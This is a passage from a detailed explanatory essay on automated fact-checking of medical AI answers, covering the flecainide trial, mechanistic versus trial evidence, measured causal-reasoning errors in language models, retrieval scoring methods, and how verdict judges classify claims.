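This amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had suppressed these patients' extra beats, yet they increased deaths from abnormal rhythm, which they were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a study that recorded those events but not deaths could have missed the harm. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

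The trial refutes the advice in the flecainide answer only for patients like those who took part, and a careful verdict would include that condition. The patient in the example had a heart attack three months ago, which is close to the 90-day boundary, and the answer doesn't mention an ejection fraction. The trial also didn't show that extra beats are harmless. It tested drugs, and a drug can suppress the beats but cause death in another way. Beta blockers, which also suppress extra beats, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, though researchers couldn't tell whether suppressing the beats was the reason.

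### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The flecainide case is often cited in the dispute over what kind of evidence can support a causal claim. Evidence-based medicine ranks randomized trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. Howick observes that one dominant ranking scheme leaves mechanisms out altogether. A checker needs a way to weigh these two kinds of evidence, because its library will contain both and they will sometimes conflict.

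The best argument for ranking reasoning from mechanisms low is that it has a poor track record, and there is an explanation for why. It was used to support bloodletting, hormone therapy, antiarrhythmic drugs and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. Howick explains that so many processes interact in the body that no one can be sure of having found all those a drug affects. The same drug can even have opposite effects in different patients, and he cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. An account of three or four of the processes a drug affects may therefore be correct in every detail and still predict the wrong effect.

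Medicine has also used treatments without knowing how they work. People took aspirin for pain for a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and general anaesthesia remains poorly understood. Howick adds that waiting for an explanation can cost lives. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Similarly, Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind the excess deaths in the arrhythmia trial were unknown, and this was no reason to keep prescribing the drugs.

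Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in the health sciences rest on both mechanisms and correlations. According to a University of Kent page on their thesis, establishing such a claim typically requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that explains the difference. Their main reason is that a correlation without a plausible mechanism is likely to be spurious. For example, regions with more storks may have more births, but storks do not cause births.

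Randomization removes many spurious correlations, but not all. In a 2001 study, a researcher randomly divided 3,393 former hospital patients into two groups and had someone pray for one group, four to ten years after their stay. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter stays and fevers. Almost no one would accept that the prayers worked backwards in time, and the obvious reason is that no mechanism could make this happen. Howick replies that the study's flaws are enough to reject it: the differences were tiny, deaths did not differ significantly, and a researcher who measures many outcomes will find a few that differ by chance. He is right about the flaws, but readers would have looked less hard for them if the treatment had been an antibiotic.

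Knowing the mechanism also helps to decide whether a result applies to someone outside the trial. A trial gives the average effect in the people who took part. A drug may act differently in a patient with failing kidneys, depending partly on how the body removes it, and there may be no trial in such patients.

The two positions are closer than they seem. When Howick criticized the thesis, Williamson replied that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a randomized trial can provide. Howick objected that this reply was either circular or an admission that the trial was sufficient. Both men would accept a large, well-run trial even if nobody could describe the mechanism. Howick also accepts that mechanisms are sometimes sufficient. For example, large goitres can press on the windpipe, and radiotherapy shrinks them and is generally safe, so it should make breathing easier.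 A trial later confirmed this, but Howick doubts that the trial was necessary.

He sets two conditions for relying on such reasoning. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, including how they behave under treatment, and the argument must account for these mechanisms being complex and probabilistic. The case for flecainide fails the first condition because no one had established that suppressing irregular heartbeats would keep patients alive.

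*The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze, Williamson and colleagues, 2018) describes EBM+, a programme that proposes methods for evaluating mechanistic studies alongside clinical ones. The EBM+ group wants mechanisms to count for more, but not to replace trials. Aronson, a clinical pharmacologist, warned on a *BMJ* blog against using a mechanism to justify a treatment before anyone has shown that the expected outcome occurs. His example is Benjamin Spock's advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs so that they would not inhale vomit. Paediatricians followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

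A checker could apply much of this without resolving the philosophical questions. A good trial in similar patients can justify a verdict even if the mechanism is unknown. A plausible mechanism without such a trial usually leaves a claim about treatment unverifiable, though the goitre case is an exception. Automatic checks of mechanisms need particular care, because such a check would have favoured flecainide in 1985.

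### How often models make causal errors

In the later version of their study of medical hallucination, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models and had physicians examine the hallucinations that remained. The physicians traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in medical knowledge. If that is typical, a checker that only looks up facts will miss the source of most of the remaining errors.

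The figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often models make them, and it combines causes with timing. It also depends on physicians agreeing about why an answer went wrong. An earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper describes an exercise in which seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the hallucinations of five models on 20 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.272, on an index where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no overlap.

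In one case, GPT-4o had to put in order the history of a patient with leg weakness, bruises and loose teeth. One annotator objected that it had left out a stomach bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said it had ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third that it had placed findings at the wrong point in the timeline. Hallucination rates on this task ranged from 0.25% for OpenAI's o1 to 24.6% for GPT-4o.

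The physician Peter Farag devised a simpler test that isolates the problem of timing. In it, a woman starts coughing, later sees her doctor about something else, and is prescribed enalapril, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. The model has to identify what triggered the cough. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports that all eight models Farag tried in September 2025 named enalapril as the trigger, although the cough came first. When he tried 13 models in March 2026, 11 failed every time, Grok 4.20 was right in some runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right. This is one informal test with one story, and newer models may do better. But the wrong answer is the kind that a claim-by-claim check would pass, since enalapril does cause coughs and the woman does take it.

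Other error counts look quite different. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) covers 178 failures in 148 patients and classes 86% of them as failures of contextual reasoning and 14% as factual. The paper presents this as consistent with the result of Kim and colleagues, but its categories are much broader. The largest category, with 51 failures, is overconfidence that led to premature action, and another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how healthcare works in practice. Only the 49 cases where the system failed to adapt a protocol to the individual patient clearly resemble one of the four hidden steps, reading one population as another.

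Most of the errors reported in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) were more ordinary. Of 59 confirmed hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines, 42.4% involved a numerical threshold and 23.7% the strength or logic of a recommendation. These errors are close to the correct text, and a checker can find them by comparing the answer with the guideline. The difference from the physicians' audit probably comes more from the task than from the models. Questions about a guideline mostly test whether a model reproduces the text accurately, whereas a case record requires it to work out what caused what.

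Asking a model to reason step by step might help if reasoning is the weak point, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that it helped on a set of exam-style tests for medical hallucination. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, and 82 of the models did worse with step-by-step instructions. Performance fell less in stronger models and more when the reasoning was longer. Many of these tasks consisted of finding or classifying information in a record, so the result provides little evidence about causal inference itself. But it suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to depart from the record.

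### Seventeen hypotheses

The studies so far looked for causal errors inside longer answers. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge explicit causal claims. The 17 hypotheses, of the form "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers", came from an earlier analysis of diagnosis codes for diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room. Four clinicians had judged 11 of them supported and 6 unsupported.

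Eight models answered yes or no to each hypothesis, which gave 136 answers. For every yes, a model had to supply three scientific articles, each with its exact title, link, abstract and a supporting quotation. Two annotators then checked whether the articles existed and what they showed.

| Model | Correct answers out of 17 | Articles cited | Articles that exist | Existing articles that support the hypothesis |
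|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 |

A program that always answered yes would have got 11 right. Five of the models got 12, because they accepted all the supported hypotheses and rejected only one of the six unsupported ones. No model rejected more than three, so a checker that used any of them as its judge would have passed at least half of the false causal claims.

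In this study, Llama 4 Maverick gave the most correct answers, but only one of its 42 citations was a real article that supported the hypothesis. Across all models, 103 of the 369 cited articles existed, and the annotators could confirm only nine quotations. They found seven articles that reported only an association, so the models invented evidence far more often than they presented a correlation as a cause.

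Some models did identify confounding when they rejected a hypothesis. One hypothesis linked high blood fats to vaccination. Gemini Pro wrote that the two may occur together because of age, other illnesses and how often people see a doctor, without one causing the other.

The study tested each model's ability to reject false claims on only six hypotheses, so a single answer moves the rate by 17 percentage points. The prompt probably encouraged false acceptance, because it told the model to imagine that it was a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". The correct answers come from the judgement of four clinicians, not from trial results. GPT-4o's figures are also hard to reconcile, because it supposedly missed nearly half of the supported hypotheses but cited about as many articles as models that accepted almost every hypothesis. Half of the models reported that they did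 not search for documents, and all eight are well behind the best models of late 2026. Current systems with search should invent far fewer articles, but that alone would not make them better at rejecting a false cause.

In *Identifying symptom etiologies using syntactic patterns and large language models* (2024), Taub-Tabib, Shamay and colleagues had GPT-4 list the causes of chest pain, jaundice and hiccups. A search then fetched sentences from the literature for each cause, and the model discarded any sentence that did not state or imply causation. Causes left without a sentence dropped off the list. This filter removed every false cause but also some true ones. The share of listed causes that were correct rose from 94.6% to 100%, while the share of all known causes that the list contained fell from 31.1% to 23.5%. However, the filter tested only how a sentence was worded, and researchers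 sometimes write "causes" when their study found only a correlation.

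## Why retrieval finds matching words instead of relevant evidence

A judge can tell an effect from a correlation only if the search has found a study that measured the effect. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, covers about 30 million documents, and a checker typically gives the judge five to 16 passages. Reading every document closely for every claim would take too long, so the search computes a quick similarity score for each passage and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This works well for finding passages on the same topic as the claim, but the score is a poor indicator of what a study found.

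### Two ways to rank passages

The older way is to compare words. Most searches of this kind use a formula named BM25, which adds up a score for each word of the query that also occurs in the passage:

score(q, d) = sum over the words t in q of w(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ L))

Here q is the query, which for a checker is the claim, and d is a passage. The number of times t occurs in the passage is f, the passage's length in words is |d|, and L is the average length of all passages. The weight w(t) is higher for rare words:

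w(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the library, and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long passages. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) and *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026), two studies of biomedical search, both use k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With these settings, a word in a passage of average length contributes its weight if it occurs once, 1.31 times its weight if it occurs twice, and never more than 1.9 times its weight.

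The newer way is to compare embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, after training that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The embeddings of the claim and the passage are two lists of numbers, u and v. Their dot product, u · v, is found by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the products. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing u · v by ‖u‖‖v‖ gives the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 when u and v point in the same direction.

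Embeddings can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", which BM25 treats as unrelated. But one widely used small network represents every text with 384 numbers, whether it is a short claim or a whole paragraph about a trial, so details get lost. MedCPT, a popular medical retriever, was trained on the articles people clicked on after searching PubMed, and a click shows that an article looked relevant, not that it supported any claim.

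Many systems combine the two methods. In one common scheme, a passage scores 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) in each method's list, and the sum of the two scores determines its final rank.

### The wrong passage wins

Suppose the splitter keeps the link that the word "so" expressed in the flecainide answer and writes the claim as "Flecainide lowers risk by suppressing extra beats". Two constructed passages of 16 words each compete for the judge's attention:

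- Passage A: "Flecainide suppresses extra beats. Within days of starting flecainide, most patients had few extra beats left."
- Passage B: "After a myocardial infarction, patients with ventricular ectopy had higher mortality on flecainide than on placebo."

"Ventricular ectopy" is a technical term for the extra beats. The search ignores "by", treats "suppressing" and "suppresses" as the same word, and uses the settings above. Both passages are of average length. The weights are invented but realistic. A word with weight 7 occurs in about one passage in 1,100, and a word with weight 2 in about one in seven.

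| Word in the claim | Weight | Score in passage A | Score in passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| flecainide | 7 | 9.2 (occurs twice) | 7.0 |
| suppress | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| beats | 4 | 5.2 (occurs twice) | 0 |
| extra | 3 | 3.9 (occurs twice) | 0 |
| lowers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| risk | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22.3 | 7.0 |

Passage A scores three times as high as passage B, although A contains nothing about risk and B refutes the claim. In a real library, many passages like A could fill the top five results and keep B from reaching the judge.

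The technical vocabulary is only part of the problem. If passage B read "After a heart attack, patients with extra beats had a higher risk of death on flecainide than on placebo", its score would rise to about 15.5, still well below passage A's. Most of the claim's words describe the drug's action on the beats, so a passage about that action will match it best. An embedding search would probably match "ectopy" with "extra beats", but it too would tend to favour a passage that resembles the whole claim.

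### What a similarity score leaves out

A passage can share nearly all its words with a claim and still contradict it or leave it unresolved. The invented passages below all resemble the claim "Flecainide lowers mortality after a heart attack".

| Difference | Passage | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Flecainide did not lower mortality after a heart attack. | Contradicts it |
| Direction of effect | Flecainide raised mortality after a heart attack. | Contradicts it |
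| Population | Flecainide lowered mortality in people who had never had a heart attack. | Leaves it open |
| Dose | A tenth of the usual dose of flecainide lowered mortality after a heart attack. | Leaves the usual dose open |
| Study design | A man who took flecainide after a heart attack was alive ten years later. | Leaves it open |
| Association instead of effect | Patients whose doctors had chosen flecainide after a heart attack had lower mortality. | Leaves it open |

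Real trials also produce findings that are this easy to confuse. *DoAtlas-1*, a 2026 paper on turning medical studies into structured causal claims, gives an example from a trial of abrocitinib, an eczema drug. After 16 weeks, the share of patients whose eczema had improved by at least 75% was 29.7 percentage points higher on abrocitinib than on placebo. The share was 5.1 points lower on abrocitinib than on dupilumab, another eczema drug, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both results come from the same article, so a search can find the right article and still return the wrong comparison.

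Sahoo and colleagues at GE HealthCare tested how well different searches find evidence against a claim. They used 188 scientific claims, of which published abstracts supported 124 and contradicted 64. A small language model sorted the search results by whether they supported or contradicted the claim. Each claim scored 1 if the highest-ranked correct abstract came first in the list, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third and so on.

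| Search | Average score for supporting evidence | Average score for contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of each query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, then a filter for negation | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25, then the same filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the score of 0.023 to embeddings that can't distinguish a statement from its negation. Their results only partly support this, because that system also ranked abstracts by a special formula that they suspect of suppressing real contradictions. With the filter, embeddings did as well as BM25, so the filter mattered more than the ranking method.

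The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negating expressions, such as "no evidence of". That works for a study that found no effect, but it would discard passage B, which refutes the flecainide claim without any negation.

The task is harder in a full-size library. In a 2025 contest at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, systems had to find PubMed articles that supported a given sentence and others that contradicted it. An automatic judge gave the systems F1 scores of up to 67.7 out of 100 for supporting articles and 15.7 for contradicting ones. Human assessors checked eight entries and found no valid contradicting articles in three of them. The best entry had a precision of 8.3% for contradicting articles. Some of the sentences may have been true and had no contradicting articles in PubMed, which would lower the scores. Even so, a checker built on such a search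 could seldom refute a false claim.

Similarity is also a weak test of whether retrieved passages support an answer. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used it to examine 5,767 answers that six models had written from retrieved web pages. The method links a sentence to a passage if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4, then scores the answer by how well its sentences connect to the evidence. Hallucinated answers scored lower than sound ones for the Llama 2 models, as intended, but higher for GPT-4. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, added a step that the web pages did not contain but got a perfect score because it copied their phrasing.

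Shen concludes that this kind of check fails when text is fluent and close to its evidence. The GPT-4 result is based on few cases, because only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers, about six in the test set, contained a hallucination. The models are also old, and the questions were not medical. But the explanation should apply more widely, because a model that writes better produces errors that look more like the source.

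### When no single document settles the claim

For some claims, no passage in the library provides enough evidence, however good the ranking. Suppose an answer states that a drug is safe for a patient who is over 75, has diabetes and kidney disease, and takes a blood thinner. If each of these four traits independently applied to one in five trial participants, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would have all four. That is 16 people in a trial of 10,000, too few to show whether the drug is safe for them. These traits often occur together, but trials also often exclude patients who have several of them.

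The evidence on such a patient is spread across a trial in younger people, a study of how the kidneys remove the drug, and a report of an interaction with blood thinners. Each resembles only part of the claim. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) calls documents that support an intermediate reasoning step "bridge documents" and explains that searches rank them low because they relate to the query only indirectly. Sometimes the query names the things to look up, such as the drug and the kidneys. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the query doesn't contain the inference that connects it to the evidence.

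Searching for each condition separately finds more documents but can separate conditions that belong together. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Enhancing LLM Generation with Knowledge Hypergraph for Evidence-Based Medicine* with a text that recommends catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue, for intra-atrial reentrant tachycardia, one kind of fast heartbeat. When a model broke the text into linked pairs of terms, it dropped "intra-atrial reentrant", so ablation was presented as the most effective treatment for fast heartbeats in general.

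Dou and colleagues instead store each piece of evidence as a short text linked to all the terms it involves. They built a library of 806,495 such pieces from guidelines and drug descriptions. On a test of medical decisions that they wrote, the library raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, from 60.9 to 77.8, and that of GPT-4o from 72.4 to 75.9. On a test of recognizing hallucinations, both models gained only 0.6 points. Keeping the conditions together seems to help a model much more with advising on complicated cases than with spotting false statements.

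### How often medical searches find what is needed

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of how often retrieved passages are relevant. It used 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each question, the retrieval model MedCPT fetched 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts compared the passages with 1,925 statements that correct answers to the questions must contain. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partially supported one of these statements.

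| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that any passage supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Retrieval did worse on exam-style questions, probably because they describe a patient at length and most of the details are irrelevant to the answer. Those details still count toward the similarity score.

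GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B were then given the 16 passages and answered the questions, citing their sources. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages. Its precision was 41% and its recall 49%, while Llama's precision was 43% and its recall 27%. Both models selected evidence better than random picking, which would have had a precision of about 22%, but they cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors was six percentage points lower with the passages than without them.

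A checker searches with a claim instead of a question. A claim is usually shorter and more specific, which could make the search easier, but if the claim is false, its wording directs the search towards passages that make the same mistake.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is the model's weak use of evidence, not the search alone. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions with four search methods and four text collections. Retrieval usually changed the results by no more than one or two points, and passages from Yahoo! Answers helped about as much as PubMed abstracts. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and at most 80.9% with it.

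Those results don't show that the searches worked. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not check whether the passages were relevant, and the choice of method would also make little difference if all four methods mostly missed the evidence. They scored free-text answers mainly by word overlap with a reference answer, and that score barely changes if an answer says a drug raises a risk instead of lowering it.

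*Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) used 1,000 questions about patients' medical notes, each with a known source passage. The best system placed the source among its first ten results for 606 questions. It found the source but ranked it lower for another 172, and did not find it for the remaining 222. Answers were correct 63.4% of the time when the source was in the first ten results and 25.9% of the time when it was not, so more than a third were wrong even with the source available.

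When a search misses the evidence, a checker may count a true statement as a hallucination. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assess 97 randomized trials for bias and explain each assessment. To check the explanations, they split every trial report into overlapping chunks of 1,400 characters and used BM25 to select five. GPT-5 then judged whether those chunks supported the explanation. The models' assessments were 90–98% accurate when reduced to two categories, but the chunks supported only 60–65% of the explanations.

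Liang and colleagues count most of the rest as hallucinations. The top BM25 scores were about the same for all three models, at 30–31, so they infer that differences in retrieval did not cause the differences in hallucination. But a high BM25 score means only that a chunk shares words with the query, and the query included the model's own explanation. The right chunk may have ranked sixth and been left out. Some explanations may also have correctly observed that a report omits something, and no single chunk can show that. The search was easy here because it started with the right report and only had to find the right page.

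### Searches that require a diagnosis first

*R2MED*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), tests search with 876 queries that are connected to their relevant documents by an unstated medical conclusion. A query might describe an 82-year-old woman's symptoms and ask for the next test, while the relevant document describes an examination of the bowel with a swallowed camera. A searcher would have to work out what is probably wrong with her before knowing to look for that document.

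It scores a search on its first ten results with a measure named nDCG@10:

nDCG@10 = (sum over ranks r from 1 to 10 of g(r) ÷ log₂(r + 1)) ÷ (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

The relevance of the document at rank r is g(r), which is zero if the document is irrelevant. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If a query has only one relevant document, the search scores 100 if it ranks that document first, 50 if it ranks it third and 0 if the document isn't in the first ten.

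| Search | Score on R2MED | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | 9.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BM25 | 15.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| NV-Embed-v2, the best of 15 retrievers in 2025 | 31.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| NV-Embed-v2 with queries expanded by GPT-4o | 41.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ReasonEmbed, a retriever trained on reasoning tasks | 43.2 | *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* |
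| GroupRank, which reorders another retriever's results | 52.3 | *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* |

NV-Embed-v2 scored 63.2 on a general search test, twice its score on R2MED. MedCPT came last of the 15 retrievers, although it was built for medicine and is the one medical studies use most. The Yale team used MedCPT, so a better retriever would probably have raised the share of relevant passages above 22%, at least for the exam-style questions.

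Progress since 2025 is substantial, but a score of 52 is still roughly what a search would score for ranking a single relevant document third. R2MED also has weaknesses. Language models helped write and label it, and the R2MED paper acknowledges that some relevant documents may have gone unlabelled, which would penalize a search for finding them.

### Rewriting, filtering and reranking

The simplest remedy is to search with different words. In the flecainide example, the query "flecainide mortality placebo myocardial infarction" would reverse the ranking. With weights of 3 for "mortality", 4 for "placebo" and 5 each for "myocardial" and "infarction", passage B would score 24 and passage A 9.2.

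A language model can do this rewriting. In one method, it writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches for real passages that resemble it. On R2MED, having GPT-4o do this raised BM25's score from 15.1 to 37.7, higher than that of any retriever using the original queries. The gain depends on how accurate the model's guess is, since Zhang and colleagues found that models with more accurate intermediate answers also retrieved more relevant documents.

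This dependence is a danger when the search is used to check an answer. If the imaginary passage says that flecainide saves lives, the search will look for texts that agree. A neutral question, such as what happened to mortality in patients who took the drug, does not favour either verdict.

Filtering removes irrelevant passages after the search. Kim and colleagues at Yale trained a small model on their experts' labels to do this, and combined the filter with a second search that used the answering model's first answer as the query. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with up to 16 passages.

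| Test | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | With filtering | With rewriting | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Both remedies usually helped, though combining them was not always better than using one alone. The paper's main reported gains over no retrieval, 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, somewhat overstate the benefit because each is the best result from six settings for the number of passages. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two tests and nothing on the other three, where it already did well.

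Retrieved passages still needed filtering in late 2026. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which raw passages distracted the reasoning model during development, so its designers added a step that condenses 16 passages into five to eight points of evidence.

A third remedy is reranking, in which a slower model reads the query together with each of the top results, often 100 of them, and reorders them. In the study of medical notes, reranking raised the share of questions whose source appeared in the first ten results from 46.6% to 60.6%. The share of correct answers rose much less, from 44.8% to 48.6%.

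The reranker has to suit the material. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) reports results on clinical questions that guidelines do not cover. A biomedical reranker improved the ranking for nine of ten retrievers, while a general one made it worse for nine of ten, in one case by 49%.

A reranker also can't recover a document that the first search missed. GroupRank, the best system in the R2MED table, scored 52.3 with one retriever's candidates. In *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, Meta, November 2026), it scored only 40.2 with an older retriever's candidates. The best reranker in that comparison raised the score for those candidates from 24.7 to 44.8. The top score on a collection of general search tests was 58.0.

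### Search agents

A person who found only passage A would notice that it contains nothing about deaths and would search again. Search agents, which are language models that decide what to look up next, can do the same. This should help most with claims whose evidence is spread across several documents, because the first result can supply the words for the second search.

Repeated searching doesn't automatically make answers more accurate. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 84% of MedQA questions correctly on its own, but only 79% in a simple loop of reasoning and searching. After training for this kind of work, it answered 87% correctly.

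*MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares several ways of searching for medical questions:

| System | Average number of searches | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with one search | 1.0 | 59.4% | 4.5 |
| MedRAG, with all searches in one batch | 3.0 | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| Search-R1, a trained agent | 2.4 | 72.3% | 7.3 |
| MedAgent-R1, a trained agent | 2.8 | 75.1% | 8.1 |

The agents did better than MedRAG with fewer searches, so the number of searches can't explain their lead. Choosing each search based on the previous results probably helped, but the training may also have made the models better at answering medical questions in general.

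Agents had a smaller advantage on R2MED, where a model scored 36.8 when it rewrote queries from its own knowledge and 38.2 when it could also search while reasoning. The 2026 survey warns that chaining several reasoning steps can make a search drift from the original question.

An agent may also search only to confirm a conclusion it has already reached. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to reason from medical evidence, has a rule that fails a search if the model has mostly settled on an answer and the search is "only decorative confirmation". A checker needs a similar rule, because an agent that starts from the claim can easily collect five passages that support it and stop.

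In 2026, search agents are better at finding evidence that is worded differently from the query. A strong current agent would very probably find the flecainide trial, which is famous and easy to reach with a second query. Most of the medical measurements use small open models and exam questions with one correct option, so they may understate what the best agents can do. They are less informative about obscure claims, because they don't test whether an agent finds the one study that refutes a plausible claim. The TREC contest did test this, and its 2025 entries mostly failed. Until agents do well on such a test, a checker that finds no evidence against a claim should not count that as support for it.

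## How the judge reaches a verdict and how often it is wrong

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the judge reads one claim and five passages returned by the search, and must reach a verdict using only those passages. It may answer "supported" or "refuted" only if a passage clearly settles the claim. Otherwise it must answer "unverifiable". It also names the most relevant passage and gives a one-sentence reason, so a person can trace the verdict.

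### Why "unverifiable" is not "refuted"

A verdict describes how a claim relates to the passages the search returned, so it shows whether the claim is true only if the search found the right ones. For example, the claim that flecainide lowers the risk of death after a heart attack is false. If the search returned the constructed passage B, which reports higher mortality on the drug than on placebo, the correct verdict is "refuted". If it returned only passage A, which describes how well the drug suppresses extra beats, the correct verdict is "unverifiable".

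Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, describe two opposite mistakes. A judge that treats every passage on the topic as support will accept too many claims. It would accept the flecainide claim because of passage A, for example. The other mistake is to treat missing evidence as contradiction, which leads the judge to refute too many claims. Some systems rewrite whatever the judge refutes, so they may replace a correct statement with a wrong one.

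One way to separate the cases is to ask the judge two questions. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, a system from the Moffitt Cancer Center that asks the judge whether it can deduce the statement from a database, then whether it can deduce the opposite.

| | Judge can deduce the opposite | Judge can't deduce the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can deduce the statement | Judgment error | Fact |
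| Judge can't deduce the statement | Hallucination | Coverage gap |

A "coverage gap" corresponds to "unverifiable". A "judgment error" means that the database contradicts itself or the judge misread it. A judge with only three verdicts could not report a contradiction in the database, which is a drawback in medicine because guidelines do conflict.

Many tests of judges allow only two verdicts, correct or hallucinated, so a judge without evidence has to guess. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test with 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer. The best model reached an F1 of 0.625 on the hardest errors, which had fooled all the screening models. Giving the models relevant knowledge and letting them answer "not sure" improved precision and F1 by up to 38%.

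### One changed word

A judge can do well on a test like MedHallu without knowing any medicine. People wrote the test's correct answers, and a language model wrote the false ones. When Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *MEDFABRIC*, from the same material, they found that a simple program could tell the two kinds of answer apart with 88% accuracy by looking only at vocabulary.

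The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in its own style, then change one fact in each. The resulting 646 pairs of answers usually differ by about one word. The median pair scored 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. Programs that looked only at style or vocabulary now did about as well as guessing, or worse.

The table shows the kinds of change and how often one evidence-based detector caught them.

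| Change | Example | Share of pairs | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical term | The signalling protein TNF-α becomes IL-6 | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Number or dose | A threshold of 60 becomes 50 | 30.5% | 76.5% |
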